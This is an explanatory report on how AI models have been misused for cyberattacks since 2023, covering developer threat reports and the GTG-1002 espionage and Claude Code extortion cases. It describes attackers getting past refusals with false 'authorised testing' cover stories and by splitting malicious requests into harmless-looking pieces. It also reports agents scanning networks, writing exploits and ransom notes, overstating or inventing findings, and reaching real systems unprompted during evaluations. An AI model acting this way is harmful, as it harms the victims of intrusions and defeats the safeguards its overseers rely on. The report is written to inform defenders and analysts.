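# Misuse of AI systems for cyberattacks: how developers and governments have assessed the threat since 2023

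## What counts as misuse of AI for cyberattacks, and how is the threat assessed?

Misuse of AI for cyberattacks means using an AI model to help break into, spy on or damage computer systems without permission. The models are mostly large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, which read and write code as well as prose. Analysts call the attackers threat actors, whether they are state agencies, criminal gangs or activists. Since 2023, AI developers and some governments have tried to work out how much the models help threat actors.

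An intrusion is a long series of tasks, and a model may be very good at some and poor at others. It therefore helps to follow an intrusion from beginning to end.

### An intrusion, stage by stage

Security analysts divide a cyberattack into stages, which together make up the attack lifecycle. One common version, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven stages. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, used these stages to sort real cases of attackers using AI. It drew on more than 12,000 such cases from the files of Google's threat analysts.

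Attackers begin with reconnaissance, which means studying the target's staff, suppliers and internet-facing software. A model can read many public pages and list names and likely weak points in minutes. Attackers documented by Google asked AI for research on published vulnerabilities, their targets' infrastructure and international defence organisations.

Next, the gang has to prepare a way in, a stage called weaponization. A vulnerability is a flaw in a system, and an exploit is the code or method that takes advantage of it. The glossary to *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in May 2025, calls a vulnerability a zero-day if it has no fix yet and an n-day once the software's maker has issued one. N-days stay dangerous because many organisations are slow to install fixes. Suppose the freight company hasn't installed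 a fix that the maker of its remote-access server published three weeks ago. The gang has an n-day to work with, and a model could help it build the exploit. A stronger model could search the server's software for an unreported flaw, a zero-day, which can take an expert months to find.

Delivery and exploitation come next. The exploit reaches the server and runs, or the bookkeeper receives a forged invoice and opens it. At this stage, a model often helps only by writing the messages. The gang can use it to imitate a familiar supplier in a language none of the three members speaks, and to write to two hundred other bookkeepers the same afternoon.

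During installation, the gang leaves malware on the compromised machine so that it can get back in later. Command and control is the channel the gang uses to send instructions to that malware. Both are mostly coding and configuration work, and attackers have asked models for help with both.

Attackers do the damage in the last stage, called actions on objectives. The bookkeeper's laptop does not hold the customer records, so the gang has to move from it to other computers on the same network until it reaches the database. Analysts call this lateral movement. It is difficult because the gang does not know the network and any wrong step may raise an alarm. A model might suggest the next step or take it. At the database, it might pick out the valuable files, a use that attackers in Google's records had also tried.

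For more detail than the seven stages provide, analysts use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) found that accounts banned by the AI developer Anthropic had used its models for all fourteen of the catalogue's tactics.

So far the gang has used the model as an adviser, with a member typing questions, reading the answers and doing the work. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools over many steps. Given an aim, it runs a program, reads the output and chooses what to do next. The software around the model that lets it do this is called a scaffold. A scaffold can run many agents through the night, so the gang can do much more than its three members could at their keyboards. Guru and colleagues found that the highest-risk campaign in their records used an unremarkable range of techniques but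 was set apart by its scaffold, which chained them together with little human help.

### Dual use and the edges of misuse

People in the field call a capability dual use when it can serve both attackers and defenders. For example, a thief might paste an online shop's login code into a chatbot and ask whether there is a way around it, and the shop's own programmer would ask the same thing before the shop opens. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large AI developers, says more generally that the ability to identify a vulnerability helps both those who want to exploit it and those who want to patch it.

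Tools can also serve both defence and attack. Companies hire "red teams" to attack them and report the weaknesses they find, and programmers have built scaffolds that automate this work. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC now finds threat actors using such scaffolds against organisations in several sectors.

If a developer's AI system refuses a question about a security flaw in a shop's login, the programmer may be unable to fix it, but answering may help a thief exploit it. Both would ask in the same words, so the developer has to judge from context, such as what else the user has asked for and whose systems are involved. Sometimes even the context is not enough. Guru and colleagues describe an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and unintentionally produces a working exploit that spreads by itself. They would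 want their safeguards to flag this case even though the user has no ill intent.

Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects dual use to favour attackers in the near term because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The freight company shows why this is plausible. Its lorries would stop if its own defensive agent crashed a server, whereas the gang could try another company if its agent did the same.

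Misuse in the ordinary sense requires a person who wants the attack, which excludes two related problems that the news often confuses with it. In the first, a model attacks something that nobody told it to attack. Martin writes that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords. The remedy is to contain and train the model, since banning a user would achieve nothing. In the second, the AI system is the victim. An attacker, who needs no AI of their own, might plant instructions in a document that a company's AI assistant will read, and so make the assistant act against the company. This is called prompt injection, and the NCSC treats it as a growth in the "attack surface", the number of places where an attacker can try to get in.

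The boundary is less clear for fraud and propaganda. The NCSC assesses only intrusion and leaves out influence operations, whereas Meta's safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company watches for, lists large-scale scams among its cyber outcomes. Counts of "AI cyber misuse" from different bodies therefore do not always cover the same activities.

### Uplift

Uplift is the extra speed, scale or ability that an attacker gains from AI, compared with the same attacker without it. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) uses a related term, marginal risk, for the threats that AI creates or amplifies beyond traditional methods of attack. Both terms involve a comparison with what would have happened without AI, which can't be observed, and this is the main reason we can learn so little about uplift from real attacks alone. For example, if a gang consulted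 a chatbot throughout a successful attack on a server that lacked a three-week-old security fix, the AI may have contributed nothing, because the gang might have got in the same day with a search engine.

AI can help a criminal gang carry out cyberattacks in several ways. It can increase their speed, so an intrusion takes two days instead of two weeks, or their scale, so they attack two hundred freight companies instead of one. It can also add depth, meaning that the gang gets further than its own skill and patience would allow, for example by finding a zero-day or by trying every possible route through a network when a tired human would have stopped. Finally, it can widen access, so the gang can recruit someone who could not have attacked anything before.

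Rodriguez and colleagues call gains in speed and scale "throughput uplift" and gains in skill "capability uplift". In early 2025, using models that are now long out of date, they concluded that AI mainly gave attackers throughput uplift. The NCSC's account of the attacks it saw in autumn 2026 is surprisingly similar. The AI agents worked faster than people, searched exhaustively and cost little to run, but Martin reports that the weaknesses they exploited were all familiar.

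AI can cause substantial harm just by increasing the number of attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) separates the effect of AI into changes in the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm results. In the simplest case, multiplying these four factors gives the expected loss. For example, 100 attackers who each make 10 attempts a year, with a 2% success rate and a loss of $50,000 per success, would succeed 20 times and cause $1 million in losses. If AI only doubled the number of attempts, the loss would double. If it instead added 50 novices who each made 10 attempts with a 1% success rate, the loss would grow by $250,000. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open how to weigh many novices who each get slight help from AI against a single attacker whom AI helps to cause enormous harm.

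The threat also depends on which stage of an attack AI helps with. If a gang takes two days to forge an invoice and twenty to move through the victim's network, a model that forges invoices instantly saves only two of the 22 days. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore look for bottlenecks, the stages that have traditionally required the most time, skill or money from attackers. They worry most that AI will make those stages quick, easy or inexpensive.

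The cleanest way to measure uplift is an experiment that compares people working with and without AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment, carried out at the research organisation RAND and commissioned by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted a set of hacking challenges, half of them with leading AI models. On the easiest of three complete attacks, AI raised the completion rate of novices by 18 percentage points and that of technically trained people by 5. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and trained people who finished did so 1.4 times faster. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, so chance could have produced them, and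 almost nobody managed the harder attacks with or without AI. The models also refused requests from half of the people using them.

That finding was out of date within weeks. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20, and the people running it supplied no meaningful security knowledge. This second exercise had no control group, but the first serves as a rough one, since people with eight hours and a 2025 chatbot almost never solved the harder challenges. The uplift in access on exercises of this kind now looks very large. The first exercise, with its sample of 157, had mostly measured how well people work with a chatbot, and attackers no longer had to work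 that way by the time its results came out.

### Three kinds of evidence

Challenges like RAND's are capability tests. The simplest are capture-the-flag tasks, self-contained exercises that a model solves by finding a hidden string of text. A more ambitious test uses a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model can try an attack of many steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two ranges, a corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over and an industrial control system that takes 7. Testers can repeat these exercises and use them to compare models. They can also run them before anyone outside the laboratory has access to a model, so capability tests provide the earliest evidence.

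Test environments are easier to attack than real systems. The Frontier Model Forum notes that capture-the-flag tasks specify exactly what the model should look for, that models may have been trained on published solutions, and that ranges often have no defenders. Results also depend on how good a scaffold the testers build, so two laboratories can get different scores from similar models. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, says there are no widely accepted criteria for assessing what generative AI can do in attack or defence. Some of these objections are becoming weaker. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that on 1 December 2026 the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk because two models had solved AISI's hardest range, in which the builders had planted no flaws.

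Even a perfect test would measure only ability, which attackers may not use. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. Software makers issued fixes at record rates over the summer, but Martin wrote that in late September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November the NCSC was reporting a "marked rise" since September. It attributed this largely to ready-made scaffolds combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access, which anyone watching only the strongest models would have missed.

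Developers publish threat reports describing real-world misuse that they found and stopped on their own services. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how investigators pick up suspicious activity from automated detection, partners or public sources, study what the user was doing, identify them where the evidence allows, ban the accounts and share what they learned. These reports cover real attackers with real aims, and often show in detail what the attackers asked for.

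They also have a large gap, because a developer sees only its own customers' activity. If the gang runs an open model on its own computer, no developer can see what it does, and if it splits its questions among several services, each developer sees only some of them. Google sees somewhat more, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of other companies' tools as well as its own Gemini. A rising count of cases can result from better detection as well as from more misuse, a possibility that Guru and colleagues concede for their own figures.

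Malicious use is also distinct from harm. A developer may watch a customer build working malware and never learn whether it infected anything. Guru and colleagues want to catch such cases early, so their risk score registers them even without evidence of a victim. They say that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed. Two incidents in the GAO report illustrate the distinction. In one, from June 2026, a threat actor set several agents to test malicious code against security products, and the summary names no victim. In the other, from February, a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services did compromise devices, but it is doubtful that AI provided uplift, because the attacker used stolen credentials on machines with weak passwords and no second login check.

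Intelligence forecasts try to assess the threat beyond what tests or a single platform can show. The NCSC combines classified intelligence with industry, academic and public material, and uses set phrases such as "realistic possibility" and "highly likely" for fixed ranges of probability. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges it "highly likely" that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors, and unlikely that it will fundamentally change their goals. Forecasts can cover attackers whom no developer has caught, and they give organisations time to prepare. But outsiders cannot inspect the classified evidence, and many of the judgements are too general to be proved wrong. It is hard to measure, for example, whether attackers have become "more efficient". Predictions with dates are better because anyone can check them later. In November 2026, the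 head of the NCSC said that Britain was likely to face AI attacks on its critical infrastructure by 2028, according to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026).

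## What did the first developer threat reports find?

In 2023, most of what the public knew about attackers' use of chatbots came from security companies that read the forums where criminals trade. In January, the Israeli firm Check Point reported that forum members were showing off malicious programs they had written with ChatGPT, and that one member said his was the first script he had ever made. Europol, the European Union's police agency, warned in March that chatbots would let people with little technical knowledge write malicious code. By July, sellers were advertising their own chatbots that would not refuse criminal requests. The security company SlashNext tested one, WormGPT, which wrote a persuasive email pressing an account manager to pay a fake invoice.

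Criminals wanted help from AI, and some were willing to pay for it. It was much harder to tell how much help they were getting, because sellers had a reason to exaggerate what their product could do and outsiders couldn't watch buyers use it.

AI developers can see more because customers' requests pass through the developers' own systems. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) that it was the first AI laboratory to publish reports on misuse it had stopped.

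### Five state-affiliated groups

The first of these reports came out in two parts on 14 February 2024. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) announced that the company had closed the accounts of five groups. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) described the groups and their requests in more detail. Microsoft's analysts were tracking more than 300 threat actors, including 160 state groups, by the online identities and servers they used. They passed their findings to OpenAI, which could then look for the same groups among its own users. This method finds attackers who are already known, so the five groups were not a representative sample of everyone misusing ChatGPT.

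Several of the groups wanted help with phishing, which means sending deceptive messages to get someone to open a malicious file or give up a password.

| Group | Affiliation | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russian military intelligence | Research on satellite communication and radar imaging; basic scripts |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Names of experts and think tanks; explanations of published vulnerabilities; phishing drafts |
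| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran, probably the Revolutionary Guard | Phishing emails; help with code; ways for malware to avoid detection |
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Research on companies and security tools; scripts; translations |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Research on intelligence agencies and public figures; translations of technical papers; help with coding errors |

Most of these requests resembled ordinary office work. Emerald Sleet, which posed as universities and charities to spy on foreign specialists on North Korea, used ChatGPT to identify those specialists. Forest Blizzard's questions about satellites may have related more to the war in Ukraine than to hacking. Salmon Typhoon used the model much like a search engine, and the model refused when the group asked for code that looked malicious. Crimson Sandstorm came closer to an attack. It asked how to disable antivirus software, and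 one of its phishing emails was meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the group had built.

The two companies reached nearly the same conclusion. Microsoft called AI "another productivity tool" for attackers and had found no significant attacks that used the models it was monitoring. OpenAI wrote that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cyber tasks, beyond what attackers could already do with public tools that did not use AI. It had found the same thing earlier when it tested GPT-4 with outside security experts.

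OpenAI repeatedly considered whether an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. It did not assess how long that would have taken or whether the particular attacker would have managed it, and it could hardly have learned either from its own records.

Microsoft also proposed nine categories for attackers' use of language models, as an addition to MITRE ATT&CK, and OpenAI adopted them for its later reports. They classify requests by purpose, such as reconnaissance, scripting or social engineering (manipulating people rather than machines). Asking which content management systems are popular abroad and asking how to find servers with a notorious flaw both count as reconnaissance. The categories are useful for comparing groups, but they can't be used to measure uplift because they don't record how hard a request was or how much the answer helped.

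### The same verdict, again and again

Between January and October 2024, OpenAI disrupted more than 20 operations, most of them involving propaganda or other deception. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) describes three cyber cases, including one in which OpenAI was the target. A group that analysts call SweetSpecter, probably based in China, emailed OpenAI employees, posing as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem. The attachment would have given the group control of the employee's computer, but the company's filters stopped the emails before they reached any work inbox. Investigators traced the servers behind the campaign and found that the group also had ChatGPT accounts. It had been asking about vulnerabilities in various applications, which themes would interest government employees, and which attachment names would get past filters.

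CyberAv3ngers, a group with reported links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, is more worrying. It attacks the industrial controllers that run water and energy systems, and OpenAI cites two incidents from late 2023, a compromise at a water authority in Pennsylvania and a two-day disruption of water supplies in County Mayo, Ireland. The group asked ChatGPT for the default passwords of industrial devices and for lists of electricity companies in Jordan. OpenAI judged that an attacker would previously have used a search engine to find most of this. The third group, also Iranian, was developing fairly crude surveillance software for Android phones. It was also writing a tool to collect details of Instagram users' followers, which it seems to have tested on a journalist critical of the Iranian government.

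OpenAI repeated its earlier wording for all three groups, saying they had gained nothing they could not have found in public resources. Across all its cases, the company saw no "meaningful breakthroughs" in attackers' ability to create new malware.

Google came to a similar view of its own model, Gemini, in January 2025. In *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, its Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were becoming more productive but were not yet developing novel capabilities. State-backed groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini. Iranian groups used it most, and one of them, APT42, used it to prepare phishing campaigns and research defence experts. Some attackers tried to get round Gemini's safeguards, mostly by pasting in prompts that others had published, but these attempts failed.

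OpenAI's next report, in February 2025, had eight case studies, but only one was about intrusion. The accounts in it showed signs of links to two North Korean groups, and their owners were interested in both hacking tools and cryptocurrency. They wanted help with a program for guessing the passwords of machines that accept remote logins. OpenAI again found that the model had either refused or offered nothing novel. Using ChatGPT probably did the users more harm than good, because one of them, while asking for help with faulty code, revealed the web addresses where they stored malware that security companies did not yet know about. OpenAI passed the addresses on, and several companies' products now detect the files.

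Anthropic's first report of this kind, *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (March 2025), described four cases and reached a more worrying conclusion. In one case, a user with limited technical skill started with simple scripts and, with Claude's help, moved on to malware that would normally take more expertise to write. Anthropic had no confirmation that the user ever deployed it. Unlike the other findings, this one concerned how much the model had increased one person's ability, and the increase was considerable.

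In June 2025, OpenAI published ten more cases, four of them probably from China. According to TechRepublic's *New OpenAI Report*, one of the two cyber cases was "ScopeCreep", in which a Russian speaker used ChatGPT to write and refine malware for Windows. Another case is more informative about how much AI helped its users. People whose behaviour matched North Korea's known schemes were applying for remote technology jobs under false identities. In earlier campaigns they had written fake employment histories by hand with ChatGPT's help, and now they were trying to automate the work so that each application fitted the job advertisement. OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that AI probably made these applicants more efficient, but that using it at every step also exposed every step to investigators. The company could not tell how many of them got jobs.

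### Old playbooks

By October 2025, OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks in 20 months. The best-known summary of the findings comes from that month's report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, in which Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) wrote that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster, not gain novel offensive capability".

A playbook here is an attacker's established routine. Spies who use phishing, for example, pick a target, invent a sender the target will trust, write the message, and maintain the malware it delivers, as they did long before 2022. Bolting AI onto the routine means keeping these steps but giving some of the work to a model, such as translating the message or finding a bug in the malware. None of the seven case studies in the full report, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), describes a routine designed around AI from the start.

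One of the three cyber cases fits the description closely. A group of Chinese speakers sent phishing emails to people in Taiwan's semiconductor industry and at American universities and think tanks. They used ChatGPT to write polite, formal emails in Chinese, English and Japanese, often asking it to adjust the tone or swap in a regional term. They also used it to repair and extend their malware. OpenAI thought them competent but unsophisticated. The group discussed in detail how to encrypt their malware's traffic, but then used a simple key that never changed. They also left implausible contact details in the signatures of otherwise polished emails. OpenAI judged that they valued speed and fluency in the target's language.

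Another case suggests that attackers can easily work around a refusal. A Russian-speaking developer with apparent ties to criminal groups asked ChatGPT for malicious programs, and it refused. The developer then asked for the components one at a time, each of which might have had an innocent use, and probably put them together elsewhere. Some of the requests required deep knowledge of Windows, so the developer was not a beginner relying on the model. OpenAI found no sign that the developer had gained anything unavailable from public sources, but acknowledged that it could not verify what happened outside its platform.

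OpenAI's reports then moved away from intrusion. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) contains case studies of two scams, four influence operations and a set of probably Chinese accounts that drafted deceptive emails to American officials and analysts. In one of the influence cases, a user connected with Chinese law enforcement used the term "cyber special operations" for campaigns to harass and silence critics of the government.

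The company's later reports continue in this direction. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two propaganda campaigns, and its August and October reports, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) and *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, describe Russian and Iranian ones. In September the company exposed a campaign to extract its models' private reasoning, probably to help train a rival model. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators manipulated the models' answers and did not break into any database.

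OpenAI chooses which cases to publish and has never presented them as a complete count, so its reports are not evidence that intruders had stopped using ChatGPT. Anthropic and Google were publishing serious intrusion cases over the same period.

### Was novelty the right test?

OpenAI had good reasons to ask about novel capability. A company about to release a model needs to know whether it will give attackers something they could not otherwise have. In October 2024, OpenAI connected its finding to this release decision, citing its judgment under its safety framework that GPT-4o did not materially advance the exploitation of real-world vulnerabilities. A developer can also answer the question with the evidence it holds, because an investigator can read the request and the reply and check whether a search engine or a free tool would have done as well.

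Existing defences should still work if attackers are using familiar methods, so Microsoft advised its customers in 2024 to keep up basic measures such as a second login check. OpenAI's email filters stopped SweetSpecter's messages without anyone needing to know whether a chatbot had helped write them.

Greater speed does not always bring greater harm, either. One influence operation in the October 2024 report praised the government of Azerbaijan and used AI to run about 150 accounts on X and Facebook. OpenAI thought that this would once have taken a large team, but most of the posts that OpenAI identified got few or no reactions. The operation also depended so heavily on ChatGPT that when OpenAI closed its access, the known accounts stopped posting for weeks.

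Attackers have never needed new techniques to do most of their damage. A gang that uses AI to write to two hundred bookkeepers in an afternoon may find many more victims than it would by hand, even though its technique is not new.

The nearest thing to a real example is a romance scam that OpenAI called "Date Bait". It was run from Cambodia and posed as a dating agency for young Indonesian men. An AI chatbot played a flirtatious receptionist, and human staff used ChatGPT to write and translate their messages. Judging from what the scammers typed, they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify these figures, and it believed that targeted advertising on social media had done much to bring in the victims, so we cannot say how much of the money AI was responsible for. Romance scams are far older than chatbots, so a test of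 novelty would put the AI's contribution at roughly zero. That seems wrong, because the business relied on AI for conversation, translation and daily accounts.

The word "novel" is also ambiguous. OpenAI used it to mean new to the world, or at least unavailable from public sources. Instructions for breaking into computers have been public for decades, but most people could not follow them. A model that turns this public knowledge into a working program gives a new capability to someone like the inexperienced malware author Anthropic described, even if every line of the program resembles something already online. The agent that Sperisen and colleagues tested is a stronger example, since it completed whole attacks without an expert's guidance or a new technique.

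Another weakness of asking whether a model provided a novel capability is that the answer is the same whether the model saves an attacker five minutes or five months. OpenAI answered no in February 2024, when its best model was GPT-4, and again in much the same words in October 2025, when its models were far better at programming. Attackers were probably getting more help each year, which the question could not measure, though stronger safeguards may instead have cancelled out the improvement.

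Through 2025, OpenAI and Google had found no attacker who had obtained a new kind of attack from their models, and they were well placed to notice one. But the sentence about old playbooks also includes an acknowledgment that attackers were moving faster. Those who took the finding as reassurance wrongly assumed that an attack had to be new to be harmful. The reports also contain no measurements to support the claim that speed alone was already causing great harm. None of OpenAI's cyber cases gives the hours an attacker saved or compares the number of victims with and without AI.

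By March 2026, Microsoft had replaced its single measure of the threat with a distinction between AI as an accelerator of attacks and AI as a weapon. It had also begun to see attackers experiment with AI agents, but not yet at scale, because the agents were still unreliable and risky to use.

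## When did AI begin to carry out attacks as well as assist them?

AI models were carrying out large parts of real intrusions by the summer of 2025, although people still chose the targets and approved the important steps. At the time, OpenAI was still finding that attackers used ChatGPT to do familiar work faster. In November 2026, Google reported what it believes is the first attack to run from start to finish without a person.

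AI began to carry out attacks when attackers went from asking chatbots for advice to using agents to act on victims' computers. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, describes how quickly this happened. In March 2025, attackers were copying and pasting from a chatbot. After Anthropic released Claude Code, they used it to write scripts faster, and by September one group was using it to do most of an intrusion. Because Claude Code was already an agent, attackers didn't have to build much of what they needed.

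### One extortionist and seventeen organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described the first well-documented case. One criminal used Claude Code to steal data and then demanded money to keep it private. Anthropic counted at least 17 organisations potentially affected within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

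The criminal gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions, which listed preferred methods and included a cover story about authorised security testing. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems to find vulnerable ones, collected passwords inside the networks it entered, and extracted the data. It also disguised the criminal's tools so that antivirus software would not recognise them.

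Claude then helped with the extortion. It read the victims' stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that quoted figures from those records. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000, with deadlines of two or three days. For some victims, Claude also drew up a "profit plan" that compared blackmailing the organisation with selling its data or blackmailing the individuals named in it. Anthropic wrote that the model had made strategic decisions as well as tactical ones.

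Anthropic's accounts differ on how much the criminal did. Klein said at the time that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. Three months later, the company wrote that humans had "remained very much in the loop" in this case. Both could be true if the criminal gave the orders and Claude did everything else, but the earlier description suggests the criminal was much less active. Anthropic did not say whether any victim paid.

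Security researchers call this style of attack "vibe hacking". The operator sets a general goal, such as getting into whatever a stolen password will open, and leaves the AI agent to work out how.

### GTG-1002

Anthropic's November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes a more ambitious operation by a group that the company detected in mid-September and named GTG-1002. (GTG stands for "generative threat group", Anthropic's label for attackers who misuse AI.) The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

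Anthropic has "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's servers and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese groups, and that its targets would interest China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday.

The group had built a scaffold around Claude Code. An operator entered a target, and the scaffold divided the attack into small technical jobs that each looked harmless, then assigned them to several copies of Claude. The operators also told Claude that it was working for a security company on a defensive test. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits and tried stolen passwords on one machine after another. It kept notes throughout, so the group could resume an operation days later or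 hand it to another team.

The scaffold paused until a person approved the move from studying a target to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to spread through the network, and the final choice of what to steal. Anthropic estimates in its shorter summary of the case that there were perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. In another, Claude took two to six hours to empty a database, and the operator's part took five to twenty minutes.

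Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, judging by the number, speed and pattern of its requests. That figure covers running the intrusions but not building the scaffold, which people did and which Klein called the hardest part of the whole system. The summary omits the word "tactical" and credits the AI with 80 to 90% of "the campaign", which is a larger claim. The AI's share of the work is also a poor measure of its control, since a person who spends ten minutes approving each attack still decides whether it happens.

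Claude made mistakes that slowed the group down. It often overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up. Some of the passwords it reported did not work, and some of its important discoveries were public information. The operators therefore had to check everything, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. To show that the AI worked at an inhuman pace, Anthropic's summary first gave a greatly overstated figure of thousands of requests per second. The company corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second".

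### The argument over GTG-1002

Many security specialists disliked the report. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated it "90% Flex 10% Value". Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses or file fingerprints that others can look for in their own records. Defenders expect a company to publish these when it describes an attack. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said the report contained nothing defenders could act on.

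Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had agreements, but had not wanted to make them public. This helped some defenders, but everyone else had to rely on Anthropic's account of what had happened, and Anthropic sells the product whose abilities the report described.

Critics also doubted that the attacks were as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. Daniel Card, another security researcher, called the announcement a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that many suspected the company of playing down the human role. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cyber defence agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the case but asked which tasks AI had accelerated compared with standard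 tools, how often people had intervened, and how reliable the results were.

Easterly's question about uplift is a good one, because attackers were using programs to scan networks and guess passwords long before language models existed. Some of the 80 to 90% would therefore have been automated anyway. Klein answered that the same work would have taken a team of about ten people. If he is right, the uplift was large, but Anthropic has not published the reasoning behind his estimate.

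Anthropic and its critics disagreed less about the facts than their quarrel suggests. Klein readily told CyberScoop that people had built the scaffold, that Claude had to wait for human review before testing a target's defences, and that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". The critics were right that this is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's headline claim of a large-scale attack "executed without substantial human intervention".

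Beaumont's complaint that the techniques were all off-the-shelf is less damaging, since Anthropic had said much the same. It reported that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools and put its own effort into connecting them. The company found this alarming because it meant that others could copy the method.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model, where someone was likely to catch them, when they could have used their own. She suggested that they wanted Washington to notice. That is possible, but a suspected Russian espionage group later ran its operations on Claude too, and worked to stay hidden from its victims. Perhaps both groups thought Claude was the best tool available.

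### A zero-day that Google attributes to AI

In both of Anthropic's 2025 cases, AI mainly added speed and scale. A case that Google Threat Intelligence Group published on 11 May 2026 suggested that AI could also give attackers something they didn't already have. Several well-known criminal groups were planning to break into many systems at once. Among their exploits, Google found a zero-day that would let an attacker who already had a valid password get past the second login check on a popular open-source system administration tool.

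Google told the tool's maker about the flaw, and the maker issued a fix, which Google believes may have prevented the attack. The attack might have failed anyway, because the criminals had made errors that probably interfered with the exploit, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). Google reported no victims.

Google concluded with "high confidence" that the criminals had used AI both to find the flaw and to write code to exploit it. Google does not think they used Gemini and had no record of their requests, so it judged from the code. The code had textbook formatting, detailed help menus and many explanatory notes like those in programming tutorials. It also gave the flaw a severity score that a model had evidently invented, since nobody had yet reported the flaw for scoring.

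The evidence that AI wrote the exploit is much better than the evidence that AI found the flaw. Criminals do not usually write tutorials for their exploits, so a model very probably wrote the code. But a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the exploit. Google's argument that AI found the flaw rests on the type of flaw it was. The targeted tool's programmer had written an exception that contradicted the tool's own security rule. Conventional scanners look for crashes and mishandled input, so they tend to miss such mistakes. Language models are good at noticing them, but human experts notice them too.

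John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told SiliconANGLE that there were probably many more zero-days like this one. He may well be right, since an attacker could remove most of the evidence that identified this one by deleting the notes and the made-up score.

State-backed groups were also looking for flaws in bulk. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and test exploits for them, which Google thought would have been impractical without AI. A suspected Chinese group used two open-source agent tools to probe a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security company. One of the agents kept a running record of its findings about the target and chose which tool to use next without human direction. Attackers could download a scaffold by the spring of 2026, whereas GTG-1002 had needed to build its own.

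### Four operations from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose them because they were notable and new, and warns that they are not typical. Four of the intrusion cases show how widely the use of agents had spread.

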